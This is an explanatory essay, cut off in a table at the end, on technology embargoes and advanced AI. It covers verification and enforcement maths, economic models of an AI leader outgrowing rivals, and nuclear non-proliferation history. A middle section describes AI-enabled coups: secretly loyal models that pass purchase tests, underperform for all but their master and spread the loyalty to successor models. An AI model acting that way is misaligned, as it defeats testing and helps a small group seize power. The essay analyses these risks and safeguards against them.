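# Technology Embargoes and Advanced AI: Verification, Enforcement and the Risk of Concentrated Power

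## What a technology embargo is and when one holds

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. They ran it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. CoCom's rules barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, but in April 1981 Soviet buyers obtained four nine-axis machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm. The machines could cut submarine propellers smoothly enough to make the submarines quieter. Kongsberg, a firm owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), both firms got export approval from their governments by misdescribing the goods.

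A technology embargo is a lasting restriction that keeps a technology from some or all actors. In a denial, the holders of a technology withhold it from others without their consent, as CoCom's members did to the Soviet Union. In an agreed ban, the parties give up the technology, usually by treaty, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. The target of a denial has promised nothing and will evade it if it can, whereas a party to an agreed ban has made a promise and presumably saw some advantage in doing so. Real embargoes mix the two. CoCom was a denial towards Moscow but an agreement among the sellers, and technology leaked from the sellers' side.

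Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sorted the possible regimes for AI similarly, into non-proliferation, intrusive monitoring that caps development in every country, and monopoly, held either by an international body or by whoever gets far enough ahead. Of the multilateral options, they think only non-proliferation has a strong precedent. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That makes an agreed ban on advanced AI look less likely, though there have been few such technologies to judge by.

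AI can play three roles in a technology embargo. It may be the embargoed technology, as when the United States restricts exports of AI chips. It may give one group the lead it needs to deny other technologies to everyone else. In the extreme case, this lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to allow complete world domination. AI systems may also monitor and enforce an embargo on any technology. All three roles could apply at once if a state with a lead in AI used its own AI systems to enforce an embargo on other people's AI.

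### Four conditions

An embargo holds as long as breaches are detected in time, they can then be stopped or punished, any party considering cheating believes this would happen, and a party that complies can trust that nobody will harm it anyway. Verification means finding out whether another party is keeping to a rule, so it covers only detection. Enforcement means stopping or punishing a known breach.

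Much of the technical writing on AI agreements ends with verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) leaves enforcement out of scope, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) stops once a violation is detected. Arms control had the same gap early on. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if they also fear consequences larger than the gain. He considered world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that put that country back where it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Forty years later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still considered what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance.

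*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines an agreement's critical time as the longest a breach can go undiscovered without defeating the agreement's purpose. With AI, that limit may shrink while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI, keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes work goes faster the later it starts. At the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. After one year it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but the catch-up time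 falls during the pause whenever more compute means faster research.

A government that is able to punish must still convince others that it will. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling pointed out that hardly anyone doubts a country will defend its own territory, but a government has to work to convince people that it would fight for another country's. One way is to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Its enemy then has to plan for an army that cannot retreat.

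Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which is threatening harm so that another party does not start something, from compellence, which is threatening harm so that it stops or undoes something. In his example, if I park across your road, I deter you from driving on, because whether we collide is up to you. To make me move, you have to drive at me too fast to stop, while leaving me just enough time to get out of the way. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline, and often the harm has to begin before the other side takes the threat seriously. The threatener therefore needs a harm it can keep up, and cutting off supplies suits this well. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France had announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French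 army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew.

An embargo on a technology that nobody has begun to build requires deterrence. A demand to stop a programme that is already running is closer to compellence, which is harder to achieve. A proposal to halt advanced AI development falls into the second category because companies are already doing that work.

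Either kind of threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that nobody will harm a party that complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he thinks that stopping will save him. But the steps a state takes to make its threats credible and severe can weaken this assurance, because they also lead the target to suspect that punishment is coming regardless. Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Brown University's summary of his book *The Art of Coercion* reports that strong states succeed at coercion only a third of the time. A denial with no stated terms for lifting it gives the target no assurance. Good behaviour will not get the target the technology, so it has every reason to keep trying to obtain it, and the embargo then depends entirely on how hard that is.

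### The cheater's calculation

Suppose that a party which cheats successfully gains G compared with complying, and that it loses L if the other side catches it in time. Let p be the probability of that. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p)G > pL.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives G > p(G + L), so deterrence requires

p > G/(G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, p has to be above 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the loss, p has to be above 90 percent.

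Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control treaties and also considers ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so the right frequency of checks is the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one ride in twenty is enough.

The seller and the buyers in the Toshiba case faced very different risks. The 1981 deal was worth $17.4 million, and King's College London estimates that Toshiba Machine's later punishment, a year's ban on exports to communist countries, cost over $100 million. If the value of the deal is compared with the lost sales, a 15 percent chance of discovery should have been enough to deter the firm. For the Soviet buyers, the loss from being caught (L) was close to zero, since the penalties all fell on the sellers.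 When L is zero, discovery must be 100 percent certain to deter. An embargo can therefore deter suppliers with penalties, but there is very little left to threaten its target with.

A decisive strategic advantage as the prize makes matters much worse, because G grows and L does not keep up. The harm from sanctions and lost trade is limited. A cheater that succeeds completely also leaves nobody able to punish it, so only a penalty that arrives before success matters. The threat of war might be big enough to match the prize, but war also hurts the enforcer, which makes the threat hard to believe. A larger prize also justifies spending more on cheating, and Scher and Thiergart assume that states may spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. A cheater can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that a regime's chance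 of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of misuse at declared sites but only 40 percent of secret sites, then p is about 40 percent.

Gan's payoffs give a less demanding threshold. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful breakout, a dash to the banned capability before the other side can respond, 3.2. That makes G 0.7 and L 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of discovery suffices. But he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the result depends on them. Multiplying the value of control by ten in his formulas raises the threshold to about 66 percent. As that value grows further, the threshold levels off near 70 percent, because a country that falls back into a race also puts its own share of the larger prize at risk. Meeting the threshold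 removes the motive to cheat, but at 32 percent a country that cheats anyway still gets away with it about two times in three.

The same inequality can include belief and assurance. Suppose the cheater thinks punishment would follow detection only with probability q, and that it would otherwise keep its gain. Deterrence then requires the product pq to exceed the threshold. If G equals L and q is 0.5, even certain detection only makes cheating break even. If G is nine times L, even certain detection cannot deter the cheater unless q is above 0.9.

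Avenhaus accounts for assurance by allowing for false alarms, which harm a party even though it complied. If H is the expected harm of complying, the threshold becomes (G + H)/(G + L). When G and L are both 10 and H is 5, it rises from 50 to 75 percent. Once H is as large as L, a party expects as much harm from complying as from being caught, so no amount of inspection will deter it.

### Across borders

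Inside one country, police and courts supply L, and an inspector with a warrant can raise p. Countries have no common police force. CoCom decided by consensus and had no regulatory apparatus of its own, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*, so each member enforced the decisions through its own laws. In the Toshiba case, a ministry in Japan and a ministry in Norway therefore each approved its part of the system based on the exporter's description. Afterwards, investigators were reluctant to dig deeper because the Norwegian state, which was responsible for enforcement, also had an interest in Kongsberg.

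Governments may also lawfully keep secret at home what a foreign inspector would want to see. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, largely monitors regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything so invasive. AI adds a difficulty where it overlaps with cyber weapons, which depend almost entirely on secrecy for their usefulness. Unlike artillery shells, they lose their value once a rival has an inventory of them.

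*How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that people can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology by moving. Even if nobody moves, work continues elsewhere. In Gan's model, when the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months, helped by knowledge that spreads from the leader. Aguirre therefore wants at least China and the United States to decide, each for its own reasons, against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He would add a verified agreement to assure each country that its rivals are not cheating.

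### What frontier AI needs

Building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, requires specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, and researchers. The result is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chips are the easiest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain in which the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Large data centres can be identified from space, mainly by their cooling equipment, but the practical lower limit is around 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips has chillers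 like those on a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Researchers are harder to track than chips, although employment records, interviews and protection for whistleblowers can reveal where they work and sometimes what they work on. Weights can't be observed from outside because they are just a file, and anyone who copies it has the model.

Those detection limits apply to sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source analysis of satellite images, so intelligence agencies may well do better. But detection gets harder as algorithms improve, because a dangerous training run then needs fewer chips and fits into a smaller building, so p falls while G stays the same.

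## How a lead in AI could become control over other technologies

In the cheater's calculation, G stands for what a party gains by cheating without being caught. With advanced AI, the largest possible gain is control over what everyone else may build. A lead in AI does not bring that control by itself, because owning the world's best model does not provide fusion plants, vaccine factories or missiles, or the means to stop others from building them. The leading party would have to gain control in steps, any of which can fail.

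The leader in AI begins by using it for research. It can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, day and night, so research that consists mostly of thinking speeds up. Some of this research improves the AI, which then does the next round. The leader keeps the results to itself by publishing less and holding back its best models. If rivals copy more slowly than the leader invents, the gap widens. The leader can then buy up scarce inputs, such as chips or factories. It can refuse to sell its technology, or sell only AI services that will not help customers copy its inventions. It can also threaten anyone who tries to build a technology independently, if its research has produced weapons that make the threat believable.

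The most extreme result of a lead in AI would be what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the whole world. A group could have that ability and never use it, or use it only to keep one dangerous technology away from everybody. World domination takes much more than wealth. The American economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even the four-year American nuclear monopoly did not amount to world domination. A country that outgrew all the others would still need some way to neutralise their nuclear arsenals to dominate them. Restricting a single technology may take much less, if the leader controls an input that nobody can replace.

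### A fixed head start in a faster race

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asks whether, without using force, the country that leads in AI could grow until its economy was far larger than everyone else's. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily.

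Ordinary growth does not turn a head start into dominance. Suppose two economies, of sizes 6 and 5, both grow by 10 percent a year. After ten years their sizes are 15.6 and 13.0. The larger is still 20 percent bigger, and the smaller is still 1.9 years behind. Both gaps stay the same for as long as the two economies keep growing at that rate.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. Today, extra output buys more machines but not more people to run them. With AGI, extra output also buys extra labour, which produces more output again, and the growth rate itself rises. He illustrates this superexponential growth with the formula

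Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting size and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast. If k is 1/60, the same two economies start out growing at 10 and 8.3 percent a year, and then develop like this:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader relative to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
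| 0 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 9 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| 9.5 | 120 | 24 | 5 |

The follower is always exactly two years behind. It reaches 30 in year 10, two years after the leader did. But the leader gains more in those two years as growth speeds up.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so growth has to level off before then, and once the leader slows down, the follower can catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it is ahead, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took the same share of the solar system's energy could keep its position even after others had learned everything it knew. All this depends on AGI greatly speeding up growth, which Davidson acknowledges most economists don't expect.

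### What the leader would have to do

The two economies in the table do not trade with each other. Countries that do trade draw on each other's output, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

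Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, and if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, the United States would have to rediscover how to print advanced chips. Davidson assumes that a sudden break in trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, so a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. If output then doubled every year or faster, the country would soon make up the loss. Because the leader could do without trade, it could insist on terms that preserve its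 lead. But a leader that lacked one indispensable machine might lose far more output than the countries that make it.

Prospective members might also be reluctant to join a bloc because they fear that a smaller group within it will later exclude them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government can stop one part of the economy from breaking away.

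He is much less sure about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to those who copy it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph of how performance rose with the computation spent on each answer. Even that helped others build similar systems. Customers who pay for access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

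The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are abroad. In Davidson's example, an American AI system teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots, which can then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the contract, the German firm may also keep most of the profit. To stop the technology from spreading, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales. That would make Americans poorer in the short run, and American companies might lose the customers to Chinese ones.

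Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends the existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same against the United States and its allies. A small group could also seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to block any trade that helped others catch up. In each case the embargo has to be in place before the leader becomes economically dominant, because a leader that delays restricting its technology may never become dominant.

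A single company would coordinate more easily but start with far less capital. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it passes the rest of the world after nine months, at $512 trillion. He originally thought this unlikely because he expected robots and factories to take about a year to double just after AGI. He later judged it more plausible because, after a burst of software progress, the company could use much better AI to design the robots and factories.

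### Leaks at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter. If AI made research a hundred times faster, the leader would make fifty years of progress at the old pace in six months. Spies would still need months to get into a position of trust. Human engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a rival's product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the researchers, because hardly anyone would know the secrets.

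A leader in AI can best stay ahead in other technologies if the companies copying its inventions have no comparable AI. If they do, AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier has the finished product to work from. Companies in other countries might buy access to the leader's AI or a close competitor's, so the leader's advantage depends heavily on how far rival models lag and whether it will sell to foreigners. A company that keeps its inventions to itself also gives up revenue, leaving it less to reinvest than its competitors unless investors or a government make up the difference.

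In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual and resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that within months he had found one of his key arguments "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version.

How long a lead in AI lasts depends on whether the leader alone can use its tools. Suppose a project is two years ahead when AI begins to make research ten times faster. If everyone gets the new tools on the same day, the follower covers the missing two years of work in about ten weeks. If the leader keeps the tools to itself and the follower has to reach the same point unaided, the follower needs the full two years, during which the leader does twenty years' worth of work at the old pace. Faster research therefore shrinks or multiplies a lead depending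 on whether the tools spread, so access to the best AI matters more than access to any particular invention.

### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, put diffusion and self-reinforcement into one model. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: x, the quality of their AI; z, how widely their economies use it; and h, the hardware on which it runs. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows (with the letters for the constants simplified here):

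dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz − (a brake that applies when z is larger than h)

dh/dt = ch + μy.

The constants a, b and c describe how each gap would change if nothing else affected it. When a is negative, diffusion outweighs the advantage that better AI gives to AI research, and the quality gap closes. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. When a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough that the gap widens on its own. The other constants describe how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and a higher income, y, pays for more hardware (μ).

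Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which feedback keeps widening the gaps between leader and follower, and the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time. He does not claim that the leader could then coerce anyone. His model allows three routes to this advantage.

- **Self-reinforcing research.** The constant a is positive, and AI improves AI. This is often called an intelligence explosion.
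- **A deployment flywheel.** The quality gap would close by itself, but use improves AI and better AI spreads faster than diffusion can compensate. The condition is βρ > ab. If a and b are both −0.2, it is enough for β and ρ each to exceed 0.2.
- **Reinvestment in hardware.** Chips are scarce, so the blocs can use only as much AI as their hardware can run. The leader spends its higher income on chips, which let it use more AI, which improves its AI and raises its income again. Here the condition is βμ > a(c + μ).

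The last route matters for any embargo on chips because a shortage can hold a richer leader back less than its rivals. The leader can expand its capacity faster, and the shortage then protects its position.

Since nobody knows the constants, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent of the runs, the gaps closed again. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. The remaining runs diverged slowly, leaving the leader on average only 30 percent richer after twenty years. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but had little effect on how often the blocs converged. When investment responded quickly, 46 percent of runs reached that gap after a 3-month head start and 62 percent after a 24-month one.

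These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's parameters, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive *a*, which means that research is self-reinforcing. In his model, any positive *a* makes the blocs diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Roughly 1,500 runs must have had a negative *a*, and only 82 of those reached a hundredfold gap, 80 by reinvesting in hardware and two by the flywheel alone. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a one-in-five chance and left everything else unchanged would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of runs instead of 51 percent.

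Sytsma also tested how a follower could respond once the leader was five times richer, using only runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains it needs to expand. If research was not self-reinforcing, medium-strength denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs and strong denial in 93 percent. If research was self-reinforcing, even strong denial prevented it in only 12 percent and otherwise delayed it by 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier raised the share prevented to about a quarter. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective, preventing the gap in at most 19 percent of runs without self-reinforcing research and under 1 percent with it.

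In the model, a follower's embargo can stop a lead that rests on investment but will mostly come too late to stop one that rests on AI improving itself. Even the first result assumes that the follower can impose an embargo, but a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may not control any supplier that the leader needs. The leader can also retaliate, which the model does not include.

Other assumptions in the model also favour the leader. In the model, AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably, nobody loses control of it, and alliances and political reactions play no part. Diffusion also gets no stronger as the gap grows, even though a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if it did get stronger, the gap in some of the runaway cases would settle at a very large but finite size. He also found that if AI replaced people only imperfectly, the timing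 would change, but this would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

### Does AI research compound?

Whether a is positive matters more than anything else in this model, and Sytsma had no historical precedent for a positive value. He derived his upper limit from a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They put recent software progress in AI at the equivalent of doubling the available compute every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. In their scenarios, automating AI research makes this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a factor of four. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after others have copied what they can:

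0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounded down to 0.5.

Only some of these figures are based on observation. The six-month doubling describes past progress, and studies that attribute 40 to 60 percent of frontier improvements to algorithms give some support to the assumption that algorithms account for half of progress. The fourfold speed-up is a hypothetical scenario. The one-quarter figure is a simplifying assumption about diffusion, which is the subject of the dispute, and using one-eighth instead would halve the limit.

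The calculation also describes a constant speed-up, whereas a positive a means that the lead compounds. If the leader's research is faster by a constant factor, its logarithmic lead grows by the same 0.53 every year, however large the lead already is. In the model, the lead grows at a rate of a times its current size. The two rates are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the lead grows faster in the model than it would with a constant speed-up. If a is 0.5 and nothing else affects the lead, a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's has AI four times as good after 1.4 years and sixteen times as good after another 1.4.

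Research compounds only if each improvement speeds up research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Signs that AI systems do more and more of the work at AI companies therefore show that research is speeding up, but not that it compounds. For a lasting lead over rivals, the speed-up must also stay with the company or country that produced it. The flywheel is also hard to measure. Sytsma had no data on how strongly use improves AI or how much better AI increases use, so he let β and ρ range from zero to one.

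Building hardware takes longer than developing software. Sytsma's hardware estimates are based on timelines of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If an AI system designed a better chip in a week, someone would still have to build the plant to make it, which would take years unless the system also found a much faster way to build. Most other technologies that a leader might want to monopolise would face similar delays, since a new reactor or vaccine also needs physical tests and production lines.

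### Who controls the leader

A country that keeps a technology from spreading abroad has to decide who at home may use it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use control over access to seize the state. This is power concentration, in which a few people gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. The paper's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

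Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace these people could be loyal to a single leader, even if nobody planned a coup. In one of the paper's examples, a government under threat of war buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority. If the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

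The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company that has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would make its successor secretly loyal in the same way, and the army might eventually buy one of these models. Tests at purchase could come too late, because the model would behave so as to pass them and the company might be the only organisation with the expertise to examine it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment. In 2025, Forethought still considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

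A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI may be able to seize power even if the army and civil service don't use AI. Developers will be most reluctant to release models that are good at hacking or designing weapons, for good safety reasons, but executives and senior officials could demand unrestricted use for themselves. Once AI systems do a company's research, fewer people need access to its best models, and outsiders may not learn how capable those models have become. Such a group could hack military systems or develop weapons in secret. It wouldn't need to match the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

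Exclusive access to the best AI and secret loyalties in AI models each make the other easier to achieve. Someone with exclusive access can use it to plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a secretly loyal model can deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master. If AI systems also enforced the resulting embargo permanently, the group in charge would not need anyone's cooperation to maintain it.

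Forethought proposes that developers train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting secret loyalties. Independent teams should test whether the models refuse, and inspect models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Developers should also make their security strong enough to withstand their own senior executives, disclose how they use their compute and what their models can do, and give several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. Forethought wants governments to require these measures by law or through their contracts, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. It advises against merging AI development into one central project unless other risks make that necessary.

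Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking over. It has more trust in those that one person can't switch off, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces. It also hopes to get safeguards adopted early, while even powerful people don't know who would end up in control and so have reason to want protection from one another.

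Several of the safeguards against a coup conflict with the effort to prevent diffusion that Davidson thinks a leader needs to make. Preventing diffusion is easier with a single project, few insiders and strict secrecy, while preventing a coup calls for several projects and many people who know what the AI can do. Part of this conflict can be avoided, because a court, a legislature or an outside auditor can use and test a model without receiving its weights. But anyone who can use a model can also try to distil it, so giving more people access to check the leader also increases the risk of diffusion.

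## The bans on nuclear and biological weapons

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, sooner than Washington had expected. In those four years American officials tried to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they also offered to ban it by agreement. A few prominent people wanted to threaten Moscow with war.

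The United States and Britain tried to keep the bomb from other countries by controlling uranium ore and keeping the design secret. In 1944 they set up a trust to buy up the world's uranium, above all the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had hardly any good ore and might need twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet engineers used poorer ore from Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and occupied Germany. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory that designed the American bombs, passed the plutonium design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb, but Britain tested its own in 1952.

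### The Baruch Plan and the threat of war

The offer of a ban grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wrote for the State Department in March 1946. The committee thought that inspectors could never police national nuclear programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make most of what a bomb needs. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to guess what a plant was for, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation.

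Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June 1946. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko responded with a Soviet proposal that all states ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

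Each side's plan required the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits and opened its territory while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its monopoly and learned where Soviet industry was located. If it had succeeded, only American scientists would have known from experience how to build a bomb, and the authority would have answered to a United Nations in which the United States could usually win a majority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. It is doubtful that Stalin would have accepted any plan, as he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before a UN commission approved the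 American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

Groves had already suggested the alternative in January 1946, when he wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any non-allied country's capacity to make the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and hoped that the threat would be enough.

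The Truman administration never adopted the idea, partly because the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about fifty at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Washington also knew very little about the Soviet programme. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. A threat would have had to make Stalin stop a programme already under way, and nobody could have checked whether he had complied. A state whose lead gave it good intelligence and plenty of usable weapons would face fewer of these obstacles, so American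 restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence about what a state leading in AI would do.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is an agreed ban with five exceptions. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them. All other parties promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Any party can leave with three months' notice.

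A group of exporting countries also controls supply through two lists. Its members sell the reactors, enrichment equipment and materials on the "trigger list" only to buyers who accept inspections. The second list covers ordinary industrial goods that would help a bomb programme. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes how inspectors see only specified items in those three countries and, in the five recognised nuclear states, only facilities that the government has offered.

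The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they treat nuclear material much as an auditor treats cash. For each part of a plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Seals and cameras show whether anybody has opened a container between inspections. If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, the operator has to account for it. This accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kg even if nobody had stolen any.

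The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, but they may still be too high, as the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting both to about an eighth, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

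The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Its traditional goals for how soon inspectors should notice a theft follow roughly from those times.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
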